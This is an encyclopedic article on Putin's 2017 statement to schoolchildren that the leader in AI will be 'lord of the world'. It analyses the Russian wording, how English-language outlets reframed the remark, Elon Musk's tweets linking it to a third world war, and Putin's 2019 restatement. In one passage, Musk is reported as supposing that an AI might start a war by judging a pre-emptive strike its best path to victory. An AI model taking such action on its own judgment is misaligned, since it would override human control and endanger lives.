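# Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI will be "lord of the world", and how it was reported in English

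## What Putin told the students on 1 September 2017

On 1 September 2017, President Vladimir Putin told Russian school pupils that whoever becomes the leader in artificial intelligence (AI) will be *vlastelin mira* (властелин мира), the lord or master of the world. News organisations reported the remark in English the same day, and politicians, executives and journalists have quoted it since.

People interpret the remark in two ways. On the *prediction reading*, Putin was saying what would happen to whoever led in AI. On the *boast reading*, he was announcing that Russia would, or meant to, dominate the world through AI. Choosing between them requires the context, because he said a good deal to the same pupils before the remark and qualified it immediately afterwards.

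### The lesson in Yaroslavl

In Russia 1 September is Knowledge Day, the ceremonial first day of the school year. Sherwin (2017), in *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, described children arriving in their best clothes with bouquets of flowers. Putin spent the day in the Yaroslavl region, which the state news agency TASS placed some 250 km north-east of Moscow. There he held what the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) presents as a lesson for the whole country. (Some English-language reports moved it. AIwire's *Putin* (2017), a same-day item on a technology news site, had him meeting students in Moscow, probably because the agency story it relied on carried a Moscow dateline.)

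The event was partly a careers fair. According to *President of Russia* (2017), a notice from RIA News, another state agency, Putin was to talk with participants in a careers forum called "Projector". There, Roskosmos (the state space corporation), Rosatom (the state nuclear corporation) and the Kurchatov Institute (a nuclear research centre) would help talented pupils choose a profession. Putin told the audience that companies were signing their first contracts with students at the event.

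Most of the audience watched remotely. The Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. Afterwards, *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'*, published by RT, the Russian state's English-language news channel, put the total at over one million and the number of schools at 16,000. It credited the second figure to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* also reports that 16,000 schools received live video, which is consistent with RT's mention of a satellite link.

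The lesson lasted 45 minutes, a standard Russian teaching hour, and AI took up only part of it. RT's first short item covered only the AI remark, but a version saved 35 minutes later added that Putin had also talked about space, medicine and the human brain. He spent some time on cognitive science, saying that people could use eye movements to operate systems and that researchers could study how humans behave in extreme situations, including in space. AAP's *Putin* (2017), from the Australian news agency, reported his prediction that drones would fight future wars and that the side whose drones lost would have to surrender.

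A presidential election was due in March 2018, and Sherwin suggested that the lesson might be meant to show that the Kremlin had not lost control of young people.

### What the official text leaves out

The Kremlin's English text, which the website Russialist republished, contains neither the famous sentence nor any mention of AI. It covers only Putin's opening remarks, which begin with his greeting and end with an essay competition on what Russia will look like in the 2040s and 2050s. When Putin listed the promising fields that the pupils had just seen on screen, he mentioned space exploration, new energy sources, transport, biology and cognitive science, and added medicine and education as an afterthought.

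The AI remark came later in the lesson, while Putin was talking with students. RT did not say what question or pupil's project led him to it. That context matters because the remark would mean something different as a reply to a pupil who asked whether machines will take over than as a reply to one who asked how Russia can win. The omission also means that English readers have had to depend on news reports for the passage itself.

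In RT's English version, Putin said that the future belongs to AI "not only for Russia, but for all humankind", and that it brought colossal opportunities but also threats that are hard to predict. He then made the well-known remark, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world."

According to RT's paraphrase, he went on to say that he would not like to see anyone "monopolize" the field. The Associated Press' *Putin* (2017) quoted him more fully as saying that "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position." He also said that if Russia became a leader in AI, it would share the know-how with the entire world, as it shares its nuclear technologies today.

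### The Russian sentence, word by word

Quotewise's *Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler*, a page on a quotation website, prints a Russian original for the central sentence. A breakdown of that sentence follows.

| Russian | Transliteration | Literal English |
|---|---|---|
| Тот, кто | *Tot, kto* | That one who |
| станет лидером | *stanet liderom* | will become leader |
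| в этой сфере, | *v etoi sfere* | in this sphere |
| станет властелином мира. | *stanet vlastelinom mira* | will become lord of the world |

The second *stanet* ("will become") in the quotation is doubtful and may have been *budet* ("will be"). Quotewise gives no source for its Russian, and the wrong verb could easily have come from a similar statement Putin made in 2019. *Prospects for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Bagdasaryan and Baldin, 2020) quotes that later statement from the Kremlin's website with *stanet*. In it, Putin says he has made the point before, so a careless compiler could have treated the two statements as one.

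The English reports of 2017 cannot have been influenced by anything from 2019, but they differ from each other. RT has "will become", which suggests *stanet*, while the Associated Press has "will be", which suggests *budet*. Neither is decisive, because a translator who had just written "becomes the leader" might repeat the verb for rhythm or change it to avoid repetition, whatever the Russian was. The printed versions do not settle which verb Putin used, but the recording of the lesson would.

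The difference between *stanet* and *budet* matters little here. *Stanet* ("will become") emphasizes the change into lord of the world, while *budet* ("will be") describes the resulting state. Both are ordinary third-person futures. Neither expresses a wish or a plan, and neither can take "we", meaning Russia, as its subject.

The opening words, *tot, kto*, bear more directly on the dispute. They mean "the one who" or, in older English, "he who". The pronoun is masculine only because Russian grammar defaults to the masculine, and it can stand for a person, a company or a state. AIwire remarked on the day of the speech that the "leader" was presumably a company, a country or a region such as the European Union. According to Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026), Putin narrowed the subject in November 2026, when he spoke of *countries* that lead in AI and added that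 he had said so ten years earlier.

The construction also sounds like a maxim. Russians have a common saying built the same way, *kto vladeet informatsiei, tot vladeet mirom* ("who owns information owns the world"), which people repeat as a general observation, not as a claim to own either. Listeners in Yaroslavl would have been familiar with that pattern, which encourages hearing the AI sentence as a rule about how power works.

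The noun *vlastelin* comes from *vlast'*, "power" or "authority", and sounds elevated and slightly old-fashioned. Russian readers know it from *Vlastelin kolets*, the Russian title of *The Lord of the Rings*. The full phrase, *vlastelin mira*, is the Russian title of Jules Verne's *Master of the World*, about an inventor with an unbeatable machine. It is also the title of a 1926 novel by the Soviet science-fiction writer Alexander Belyaev, in which a man builds a device to control other people's minds. We don't know whether Putin had either book in mind, but the phrase recalls adventure stories, and he could well have chosen it for that reason when speaking to schoolchildren.

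Putin had plainer words available than *vlastelin*. *Pravitel'* (правитель) is the ordinary word for the ruler of a state, and *pravitel' mira* would have suggested a world government with someone at the top. *Khozyain* (хозяин) is a master in the sense of an owner, a boss or the head of a household, and *khozyain mira* would have suggested that somebody owned the world. *Vlastelin* is vaguer than both, conveying enormous power but not what it consists of or how anyone exercises it.

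No English word quite matches *vlastelin*. "Lord" is closest in tone because it keeps the grandeur and the touch of fantasy, but it also suggests peers and God, for whom Russian has other words. "Master" keeps the sense of domination and matches the English title of Verne's novel, but it leans towards ownership, the sense of *khozyain*. "Ruler" conveys the power but loses the grandeur and fantasy. It turns a storybook figure into something like an office-holder, so the sentence sounds more like a statement about governments than it does in Russian. "Will rule the world" replaces the figure with an action, which an English reader can more easily take for somebody's intention.

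### Prediction or ambition

Putin's sentences about monopoly and sharing are the best evidence for reading his remark as a prediction. Someone announcing that his country will dominate the world would not usually add that it would be strongly undesirable for anyone to hold such a position. Putin also introduced Russian leadership with an "if", so he was treating it as one possible outcome. He had also mentioned the threats before the "lord of the world" sentence, which makes that sentence sound like a warning.

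Putin's objection to a monopoly on AI may not be pure modesty, since a country that fears someone else will get there first would also be expected to object. He compared sharing AI with sharing nuclear technology, but Russia "shares" its civil nuclear technology largely by selling it. Rosatom builds reactors abroad under contract, and its customers often rely on it for fuel and servicing for years afterwards. If Russia shared AI on those terms, it would still be the leader, and other countries would be its clients. His promise therefore rules out hoarding the technology, but still allows Russia to gain money or influence from it.

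In his opening remarks, Putin told the pupils that they had to do better than earlier generations of Russians and better than "our competitors all over the world". It was not enough, he said, to do no worse than others. He spoke of Russia's thousand years of history and of an internal "nuclear reactor" that drives the country forward, borrowing the idea of "passionarity", a kind of collective drive, from the Soviet historian Lev Gumilev. The effort was needed, he said, because Russia could not maintain its sovereignty without qualitatively new advances.

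Together with the later sentence, that suggests an argument: Russians must outdo their competitors in technology, and whoever leads in AI will be lord of the world, so Russians should set out to become lords of the world. The drone remark supports this argument because it shows that Putin was thinking about the military uses of technology in the same meeting. The setting also supports it, because telling teenagers that a field will decide who holds power in the world, at a careers event where state corporations are looking for recruits, is a way of telling them to go into that field.

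But Putin did not draw that conclusion in any of the reported passages, and the Kremlin's text supports it less than it first seems to. He said other countries had far larger populations, and in some of them "technology and modern administrative tools are much more effective than ours". He set a defensive aim, to *keep* Russia's sovereignty and improve people's lives, and he distinguished competitors from enemies ("I am not talking about enemies of every stripe"). AI was not among the fields he listed there, so a reader who joins the two passages is making a fair guess at his hopes rather than reporting what he said.

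A post on a London School of Economics blog suggests a "more benign interpretation", in which Putin meant that AI would produce new business and social leaders with the power to change industry and society, not that nations would dominate one another. The pronoun *tot, kto* allows this reading. The sentence about sharing fits it less well, because the "we" who might become the leader also have nuclear technologies to share, so at least one of the possible lords of the world is a state.

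Putin was probably making a prediction about anyone who led in AI, and he would probably have been glad for that to be Russia. His ambition for Russia was real, but it shows in the rest of the lesson and in the occasion rather than in this remark. The remark would be a boast if he had said that Russia would lead, but he spoke of that only with an "if".

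## How RT, the Associated Press and other newsrooms put it into English

DW published two pieces about the Yaroslavl lesson on 1 September, and neither mentions AI. Sherwin wrote about the coming elections and the Kremlin's standing among young people. Rescheto (2017), in *Putin the teacher gets an 'F'*, complained that Putin dwelt on Soviet achievements such as the Mir space station and had no current ones to offer. The "lord of the world" sentence became a story in English because RT and the Associated Press picked it out, and most of the reports that followed drew on one or both of them.

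### RT's three wordings

RT's article, time-stamped 14:08 on the day of the lesson, words the prediction in three ways. The headline, in quotation marks, is "Whoever leads in AI will rule the world". In the opening paragraph, whoever "masters it first" will rule the world. The wording that the leader "will become the ruler of the world" appears only in the quotation from Putin that follows.

The headline therefore quotes words that are not in RT's own translation. Headline writers often shorten quotations this way, and RT probably meant only to do the same. Still, RT, a Russian state channel, was the first to turn "ruler" into "will rule", so foreign hostility to Putin does not explain the change. "Masters it first" changes the meaning more, because it implies a race with a finishing line, whereas a leader can be overtaken.

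NewsSniffer, a website that saves successive versions of news articles, kept two versions of RT's article, published 35 minutes apart. The earlier version already has the sentences about monopoly and sharing, directly below the famous quotation, so any newsroom that took the quotation from RT and left them out had access to them. The later version added an account of the rest of the lesson and the size of the audience. A reader of the earlier version could easily have thought that Putin had given the schoolchildren a talk about AI.

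### The Associated Press and the drones

The Associated Press ran its report the same day under the headline "Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world". Its translation of the sentence begins "the one who becomes the leader in this sphere" and ends "will be the ruler of the world". The opening words closely follow the Russian *tot, kto*.

In its looser opening line, the Associated Press wrote that whoever "reaches a breakthrough" in developing AI "will come to dominate the world". Putin doesn't mention a breakthrough in any of the English translations, and "dominate" suggests holding other people down, which "ruler" doesn't necessarily imply.

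The agency also dropped a condition when it paraphrased Putin's promise to share. It reported that Russia would be ready to share its know-how with other nations, but left out the words RT quoted, "If we become leaders in this area". People who read only the agency's report would not have seen that Putin presented Russian leadership as just one possibility.

Putin's prediction about drone wars comes last in the full Associated Press story, which Fox News carried as *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence will be the ruler* (2017). Nothing in the prediction connects the drones with AI. The agency put it in its own paragraph with no linking word, and it makes sense without AI, since people can fly drones by remote control. RT did not report the remark. The Kremlin's text covers only the opening of the lesson, so it does not show whether Putin mentioned drones in the same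 answer as AI or in reply to a different pupil. It is safest to say that he made one prediction about AI and another about drones, and that the agency put them in the same story. But the other four paragraphs of that story are about AI, so readers could hardly avoid connecting the two.

Several newsrooms connected the remark with military uses of AI. The Verge's *Putin says the nation that leads in AI will be the ruler* introduced it right after a passage on how AI could control swarms of drones. At the science site IFLScience, McCall (2017), in *According To Putin, Whoever Controls This Technology Will Become The Ruler Of*, wrote that Putin had "also mentioned autonomous weapons" and seemed rather positive about them. Hamilton-Post (2017), in *Putin's Comments on Artificial Intelligence Raise Questions about Future Geopolitics and Warfare*, said he discussed AI "in the context of military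 applications". Fox Business' *Russia's Putin*, a rewrite of the agency's report, opened by saying the winner would be the "leader in military might", but nothing the agency quoted matches that phrase.

The military site TWZ was more careful. *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* noted that Putin was not specifically talking about military uses of AI, and it reported the drone prediction separately. It also said that he had previously called for more development of autonomous weapons. The newsrooms that connected the AI and drone remarks may therefore have been right about his interests, but they had no evidence that he connected them in this lesson.

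### The headlines side by side

The comparison includes four other reports. GantNews, a local American news site, carried a story that is probably CNN's, although the copy has no CNN credit. Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, published *Russia Sees Artificial Intelligence as Key to World Domination* (VOA, 2017). Fortune published *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017). Political Wire (2017), an American politics site, ran a short item based on The Verge's article.

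| Outlet | Date in 2017 | Headline | Who the subject is | Verb or noun | Monopoly and sharing sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT | 1 September | "Whoever leads in AI will rule the world" | Anyone | "will rule"; "ruler" in the quotation | Both kept |
| Associated Press | 1 September | Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world | Anyone | "will rule", "dominate"; "ruler" in the quotation | Both kept, without the "if" |
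| AIwire | 1 September | Putin: Who Controls AI "Will Be Ruler of the World" | Anyone | "ruler"; "world domination" in the text | Both kept, without the "if" |
| GantNews (probably CNN) | Early September | None on the copy | A country | "will rule"; "ruler" in the quotation | Both kept |
| Fox Business | Early September | Russia's Putin: Artificial intelligence leader will rule world | Anyone in the headline, a country in the text | "will rule"; "ruler" in the text | Both kept, without the "if" |
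| The Verge | 4 September | … the nation that leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world" | A country | "ruler"; "dominate" in the text | Both kept, at the end |
| Meyer (Fortune) | 4 September | Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World | Anyone | "will rule"; "ruler" in the quotation | Both kept |
| Political Wire | 4 September | Putin Says Whoever Leads AI Will Rule World | Anyone | "will rule"; "ruler" in the quotation | Neither |
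| McCall (IFLScience) | 5 September | According To Putin, Whoever Controls This Technology Will Become The "Ruler Of The World" | Anyone | "ruler" | Both kept |
| Hamilton-Post (All About Circuits) | 7 September | Putin's Comments on Artificial Intelligence Raise Questions about Future Geopolitics and Warfare | A country, "whichever it may be" | "dominate"; "ruler" in the quotation | Neither |
| TWZ | September | Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World | Anyone | "will rule"; "ruler" in the quotation | Sharing only, without the "if" |
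| WIRED | The following week | For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race | Anyone, in the quotation | "planetary domination"; "ruler" in the quotation | Neither in the opening paragraph |
| VOA | September | Russia Sees Artificial Intelligence as Key to World Domination | Russia in the headline, anyone in the photo caption | "domination", "dominate" | Neither in the caption or first sentence |

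Seventeen headlines from that month, including some not in the table, restate the prediction. Twelve leave the subject open, using "whoever", "who" or "leader". A typical example is *Whoever masters artificial intelligence will rule world*, from India's Zee News. In the other five, the subject is a country or nation. The twelve are not independent, because several outlets printed or rewrote the same agency story.

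The Australian broadcaster SBS and the Indian site Firstpost ran the same Associated Press report under different headlines. SBS used "Putin: Leader in AI will rule world", while Firstpost used *Country to lead the development of Artificial Intelligence will dominate the world* (2017). The agency's text does not mention a country in connection with leading in AI, so someone at Firstpost added that detail.

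### Which changes made it sound like a boast

The most common change, from "ruler" to "will rule", distorted the remark little as long as reports kept "whoever", because "Whoever leads in AI will rule the world" still applies to any leader. "Domination" distorted it more, because people usually speak of world domination as a villain's goal. WIRED opened with a joke that Russian students had begun the year with "tips on planetary domination", which turned Putin's prediction into advice on how to dominate the world.

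Changing "the one who" to "the nation" excluded companies and individuals and made the remark about a contest between states. The inference was reasonable, because Putin talked about what "we" would share if "we" led, and years later he spoke of countries himself. Nor was the wording a boast on Russia's behalf, since The Verge named the frontrunners as China and the US, "not Russia". But "nation" makes it easier for readers to assume that Putin meant his own country.

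The Verge's headline puts only "will be the ruler of the world" in quotation marks, leaving its inference outside them. Pulse Nigeria's *The nation that rules in AI would be ruler of the world* has the whole sentence in quotation marks, as though Putin had said "nation". Paraphrases continued to appear as quotations. In a report for the French research institute IFRI, Nocetti (2020) quoted Putin as saying "Whoever becomes the leader in AI will rule the world", which joins the first half of RT's quotation to the end of its headline.

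Leaving out the sentences about monopoly and sharing mattered more than any choice of verb, because without them readers can't tell that Putin objected to the outcome he was describing. Axios' *Russia, AI, and the future of war* said later in September that his more reassuring remarks "were lost in the din". That was truer of headlines and short items than of full reports, most of which kept at least one of the two sentences. Political Wire cut both and went straight from "ruler of the world" to Elon Musk's reply about a third world war.

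Some reports kept the qualifications but moved them far from the prediction. The Verge put four paragraphs in between, mostly about national security and weapons, and Fox Business put three about a quarrel over AI between Musk and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. A reader who stopped halfway through either article would have seen the prediction without the qualifications.

The sentence about monopoly also differed between reports. In RT's version Putin "would not like to see" anyone monopolise the field, while the Associated Press had him call a monopoly "strongly undesirable". GantNews reported that it would be better if no particular "pair of hands" achieved one, which sounds like a literal translation of a Russian idiom. All three leave open who the monopolist might be. The Verge narrowed this too, writing that Russia did not want any one country to monopolise AI.

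Only one of the headlines found led with the promise to share, and it exaggerated in the opposite direction. eeDesignIt ran *Putin To Share Russia’s AI Technology With The World* above text that matches The Verge's almost word for word. Putin's offer depended on Russia winning, but the headline dropped the "if" and presented the offer as a plan to give the technology away.

The reporting verbs had less effect. The Associated Press used "warned" for both the "ruler" sentence and the monopoly sentence, which fits reading the remark as a prediction, since people warn of things they would rather avoid. But a warning from the president of a nuclear power can also sound like a threat. Futurism's *Vladimir Putin* called it a "rather ominous sounding warning". AIwire chose "asserted" and Fortune "declared", which make the remark sound more like an official position than part of a conversation with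 pupils. The Verge's "predicted" is the closest description of what he did.

VOA's headline departed furthest from Putin's sentence because it linked Russia with world domination. Read literally, it said that Russia believes AI is the key to dominating the world, which is close to what Putin had said. But calling something the key to domination implies that the speaker wants to use it. The report's first sentence strengthened that impression by describing an accelerating "digital arms race" between the United States and Russia. The photo caption under the same headline used the Associated Press wording, in which *whoever* makes the breakthrough comes to dominate, so it read as a prediction rather than a boast.

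### Fortune's correction

By 4 September, Meyer thought that reading the remark as a boast was common enough to need correcting. He wrote that "some more excitable outlets" had reported Putin as saying that Russia would use AI to take over the world, and "that's not quite what he said". As evidence, he quoted the sentence about monopoly from the Associated Press and the sentence about sharing from RT, including the word "if".

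Meyer also compared Putin's worry about a monopoly with one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Musk had raised. They feared that AI might go from primitive to superintelligent so quickly that whoever was ahead would leave all rivals behind and gain inordinate power. On that comparison, Putin was repeating a concern already familiar to people who wrote about AI.

Meyer did not name the excitable outlets, and they are hard to find. None of the reports in the table has Putin saying that Russia will take over the world, though VOA's headline comes closest. Meyer may have been thinking of tabloids, blogs or social media posts that have since disappeared, or he may have been describing the impression that the headlines left.

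*In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (Bendett, 2018) suggests that some people did hear a boast, though of a different kind. Bendett recalled that "some observers" had thought Putin was hinting at unrevealed Russian breakthroughs. He did not name them either, and he thought the published figures suggested otherwise. He estimated that Russia's annual domestic investment in AI was probably around 700 million roubles ($12.5 million), while American and Chinese companies were spending billions.

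## How Elon Musk's tweets tied the remark to a third world war

On 4 September 2017, about two hours before Fortune published Meyer's correction, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, began tweeting about the remark. By the end of the day, many newsrooms were reporting Putin's prediction mainly as background to Musk's.

### The tweets of 4 September

The Irish News' *Elon Musk has a worrying prediction about World War Three* (2017) prints most of what Musk wrote. He first shared The Verge's article with the words "It begins …". His next tweet listed "China, Russia, soon all countries w strong computer science" and called national competition for "AI superiority" the "most likely cause of WW3 imo [in my opinion]". Hern's Guardian report, *Elon Musk says AI could lead to third world war* (2017), gives the time as 2.33 a.m. in Los Angeles, or 10.33 a.m. in London. The report is time-stamped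 11.58 a.m., less than an hour and a half later.

The other tweets were mostly replies. Andrew Kemendo, who ran the technology company Pair, argued that governments were bad at AI and that a corporation would build the winning military. Musk answered that governments would obtain companies' AI "at gunpoint, if necessary", according to *Elon Musk* in Becker's Hospital Review. Another user worried about an automated world war. Musk replied that an AI, and not a country's leaders, might start the war if it judged a pre-emptive strike to be the "most probable path to victory".

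He also posted two tweets about North Korea, which had tested a nuclear bomb the day before. He said the country should be low on the list of threats to civilisation because it had no alliances that would draw the rest of the world into a war. If it launched a nuclear missile, he wrote, South Korea, the United States and China would invade and end the regime. So he was using "world war" to mean a war that divided the major powers, and he thought competition over AI was more likely to cause one than North Korea was.

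### What Musk added

Putin had not mentioned war in the reported passage on AI. He spoke of threats that are hard to predict but named none. His separate prediction about drones was about war, but not one started by machines.

Musk described two ways AI could lead to war. States could fight because they were competing for the lead, or an AI could attack first based on its own calculation, which could only happen if a government had given it control of weapons. Putin objected to one party winning and keeping the technology to itself, while Musk thought the contest was dangerous whoever won. He did not comment in these tweets on Putin's offer to share the technology.

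Musk did not quote Putin, but his followers saw his comment with The Verge's headline, which had replaced "the one who" with "the nation". Musk's phrase "at national level" follows naturally from that wording.

Musk's phrase "It begins" changed the remark more than anything else he wrote. Putin had made a general statement about what leadership in AI would bring, but Musk presented it as the opening move in a race. That is closer to reading the remark as a boast, since a president who makes an opening move presumably wants his country to win. Musk also named Russia second in his list of competitors and left out the United States, one of the two frontrunners in the article he was sharing.

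Musk had already told a meeting of American state governors in July 2017 that AI was a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", as Fortune (2017) reported. He argued for early regulation because companies felt they had to pursue advanced AI or become irrelevant. In September he applied much the same reasoning to countries. He had also tweeted in August that AI was "vastly more risk than North Korea", as Segarra (2017) reported in *Elon Musk*.

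Later that month Musk and 115 other roboticists and AI researchers signed an open letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. Morris (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious than its press release, which called for a ban. The letter warned of wars fought "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend", an idea similar to Musk's tweet about an AI that strikes first. Putin's remark gave Musk an occasion to repeat his warnings and connect them to a head of state.

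### Two statements in one story

The reports that followed usually gave Putin's remark and Musk's reply together, and several added an intention when summarising Putin. The Next Web's *Elon Musk says AI ‘most likely cause’ of World War III* (2017) wrote that Putin had "made it clear that AI offered the clearest path to world domination", which suggests that he was recommending a way to dominate the world. But the report also quoted RT's translation directly underneath and mentioned his promise to share, adding "We'll hold our breath."

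*Putin says the country that perfects AI will be 'ruler of the* (Engadget, 2017) went further by attributing an intention to Russia. After quoting the prediction, it added, "In other words, Russia fully intends to be a frontrunner in the AI space." This went beyond what Putin said, because he had spoken of Russian leadership only with an "if", but "in other words" at least marked it as interpretation. TechSpot wrote that "Russia intends to be a leader" in developing AI in the middle of its account of his remarks, so a reader would think he had told the students this. The two reports share several phrases, so TechSpot may have taken the idea from Engadget. Even so, both describe an intention to lead in AI, which is a much smaller ambition than ruling the world.

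Other reports changed who the leader was. International Business Times UK's *'The cause of World War 3'* (2017) described Putin as talking about "any nation" that became a global leader in AI. Its headline also put "rule the world" in quotation marks, although the quotation in its text has "ruler of the world". Gajanan's *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause of World* (2017), in Fortune, used "whichever country". It appeared a little over two hours after Meyer's correction in the same magazine and left out the sentences about monopoly and sharing that he had used to make that correction. Browne's CNBC report, *Elon Musk says global race for AI will be the most likely*, referred to "the first global leader in AI", which suggests a race that someone wins permanently.

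The Moscow Times gave the fullest account of Putin's remarks. It kept both qualifications, reported the drone prediction separately, and included a line that the other English reports leave out, in which he said Russia had to start work on "this" today "in order not to wait in the back of the line". The line comes after the drone prediction, so "this" could mean drones, AI or new technology in general. It is the most direct call to action in any of the English reports and supports the case that Putin had ambitions for Russia in this field. But staying out of the back of the line is a modest aim, and it sounds like the worry about falling behind that he expressed in his opening remarks.

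News outlets misreported Musk too. International Business Times UK wrote that he expected the leading countries, "namely China and Russia", to cause a third world war, but he had blamed the competition between countries. The Week's *Elon Musk* attributed to him a fear of AI falling "into the wrong hands", which isn't in the tweets. The New Daily's *Forget nuclear war, Elon Musk says AI race most likely cause of* (2017) presented "It begins" and the sentence about a world war as one tweet.

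Reporters also disagreed about what Musk thought of Putin's remark. The New Daily wrote that he "appeared to agree" with it, while Deccan Chronicle's *Artificial Intelligence will likely spark World War 3* described him as "opposing his idea". Neither is quite right, because Musk seems to have accepted that states would compete to lead in AI, but he predicted a different result than Putin did.

The combined stories were also more likely to omit Putin's qualifications. The comparison below includes a CNN story that NewsChannel 5, a Nashville television station, carried under the title *Elon Musk predicts World War III*.

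| Report | How it summarised or introduced Putin's prediction | Monopoly sentence | Sharing sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hern (The Guardian) | "whoever leads in AI will rule world" | No | No |
| The Irish News | The Verge's headline only | No | No |
| Gajanan (Fortune) | "whichever country becomes the leader" | No | No |
| NewsChannel 5 (CNN) | Quotation only | No | No |
| The Week | "leaders in AI" | No | No |
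| The Next Web | "the clearest path to world domination" | No | Yes |
| International Business Times UK | "any nation who is able to become a global leader" | No | Yes |
| Engadget | "whoever is first to dominate this category" | Yes | Yes |
| The Moscow Times | Quotation only | Yes | Yes |

Only two of these nine reports kept both sentences, and five kept neither, while most of the reports about Putin alone had kept both. Reporters writing about Musk probably had only a sentence or two to spare for Putin's remark as background, and the famous line was enough to explain why Musk was tweeting. They could have left out the rest without being hostile to Putin or misunderstanding him.

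### Bershidsky's "will rule the world"

One commentary attributed the headline verb "rule" to Putin himself. Leonid Bershidsky, a Russian journalist and the founding editor of the Moscow business newspaper Vedomosti, wrote "Take Elon Musk Seriously on the Russian AI Threat" for Bloomberg View, the opinion section of the news agency Bloomberg. The Independent, a British newspaper, republished it on 6 September as *Elon Musk warns battle for AI supremacy will spark Third World War* (Bershidsky, 2017). It quotes Putin as saying, "Whoever becomes the leader in this area will rule the world."

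This is more likely to be Bershidsky's own translation than a headline paraphrase turned into direct speech, although "will rule the world" was in RT's headline and many others. RT and the Associated Press both have "in this sphere", and someone copying either of them would have had no reason to change it to "area". Bershidsky is a native speaker of Russian, and "area" is a natural translation of *sfera*. "Will rule the world" is also a fair, if free, translation of "will become lord of the world". It loses the storybook noun but keeps "whoever", so it is still a prediction about anyone.

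Bershidsky's commentary changed the meaning more than his translation did. He wrote that Musk was worried about governments, "specifically the Russian one", although Musk had named China first and expected many other countries to join in. Bershidsky also left out Putin's sentences about monopoly and sharing, and ended by saying that people should take Putin's words about "AI-based global dominance" seriously.

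He did not think Russia was ahead, however. He took "It begins" literally and objected that Russia wasn't "beginning" anything, because it already had plenty of AI research that foreigners had not noticed. He pointed out that Russia had the fourth-largest number of users on Kaggle, a platform where AI researchers work on shared problems. He also listed military projects, including AI for drones and missiles and a Kalashnikov combat module that used neural networks, but warned that state media might be exaggerating them. He acknowledged that bigger Western companies overshadowed Russia's technology firms.

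The Independent's subheading attributed to Musk the claim that "Russia's superiority in robotics field" was a major cause for concern. Musk had not said that in the tweets, and Bershidsky argues in his article only that Russia was a more serious competitor than people assumed. The subheading comes closer to announcing Russian dominance than anything else published in this second round, and it attributes the claim to Musk, not Putin.

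### How much the tweets spread the remark

RT and the Associated Press had already reported the remark three days before Musk tweeted about it, and he came to it through an article in The Verge. He can't have done much to create the impression that Meyer set out to correct, because Meyer's article appeared only two hours after the tweet about a world war, when most Americans had barely woken up, and it refers to earlier news reports.

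Musk's tweets brought Putin's remark to people who would not otherwise have read about a Russian school lesson. The best evidence is the range of outlets that covered the tweets, which included a local television station in Tennessee and a trade publication for hospital managers. There is no reliable count of how many stories the tweets produced, or of how many people first read Putin's remark in one of them.

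The tweets did not start talk of an AI race, either. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. The share of articles mentioning AI that described it as a competition peaked in 2015, two years before Musk's tweets. The search looked for "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "competition" and "superiority", so a story quoting his tweet about a world war should have counted. Putin's sentence would not have, because it contains none of those words. Yearly figures for all AI coverage are too broad to track a single quotation, but they make it hard to credit Musk with the idea of a race.

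Musk's more lasting effect was that his tweets came to be paired with Putin's remark. On 5 September CNN published an opinion piece by Gregory C. Allen, a researcher on AI and national security, which the Washington think tank CNAS excerpted as *Putin and Musk are right* (2017). The full headline continues "Whoever masters AI will run the world", a claim that Musk had not made in his tweets. Allen's article was more exact than its headline. It treated Putin's remark as a prediction that security officials in the United States and China increasingly shared, and it credited Musk with the separate point that the pursuit of superiority brings new risks.

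Later that month, CNAS's *National Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) opened with the two quotations side by side and asked whether there was a risk of an AI arms race. In October, CNAS's *The United States Can Be a World Leader in AI. Here's How* (2017) paired them again and described Musk as among those who were "more cautious". That contrast presents Putin as an incautious enthusiast for the race, which is convincing only to a reader who doesn't know that he had warned about AI's threats and objected to a monopoly.

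## How the sentence was used after 2017

On 30 May 2019 Putin repeated the prediction at a government meeting on AI policy in Moscow. In TASS's English report, *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*, he said that if someone gained a monopoly in AI, the consequences were clear to everyone: "they will rule the world". People have mixed up the two statements ever since.

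### A monopoly instead of a lead

The American military news site Defense One used a slightly different translation in *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019). There, the sentence begins with someone who can "provide a monopoly" and ends "he will rule the world". The odd "provide" is probably a translation of *obespechit'*, which can also mean "secure". The ending had not changed much in Russian. Bagdasaryan and Baldin's text has *stanet vlastelinom mira*, "will become lord of the world".

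The condition for ruling the world had changed, though, from leading in AI in 2017 to having a monopoly on it in 2019. Putin had mentioned monopoly in 2017, but in a separate sentence from the prediction. The 2019 prediction is more cautious, because a leader can have rivals close behind, and it is easier to believe that sole control of a powerful technology would bring world power than that merely being ahead would.

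Putin does not repeat his offer to share Russia's technology with the world in either English report. The closest statement is in TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019), where he said he wanted Russia to become "one of the key platforms" on which scientists from around the world would solve hard problems.

Instead of repeating the offer, Putin told the meeting that Russia had to ensure its "technological sovereignty", meaning that it should be able to build and run AI without depending on foreigners. He argued that this was necessary because the struggle for technological leadership had become a field of global competition and many countries already had AI strategies. He also gave business, the quality of life and the "security and defense capability of the state" as reasons. In 2017 he had left listeners to work out what the prediction implied for Russia. Here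 he stated the aim, which was independence rather than rule over others.

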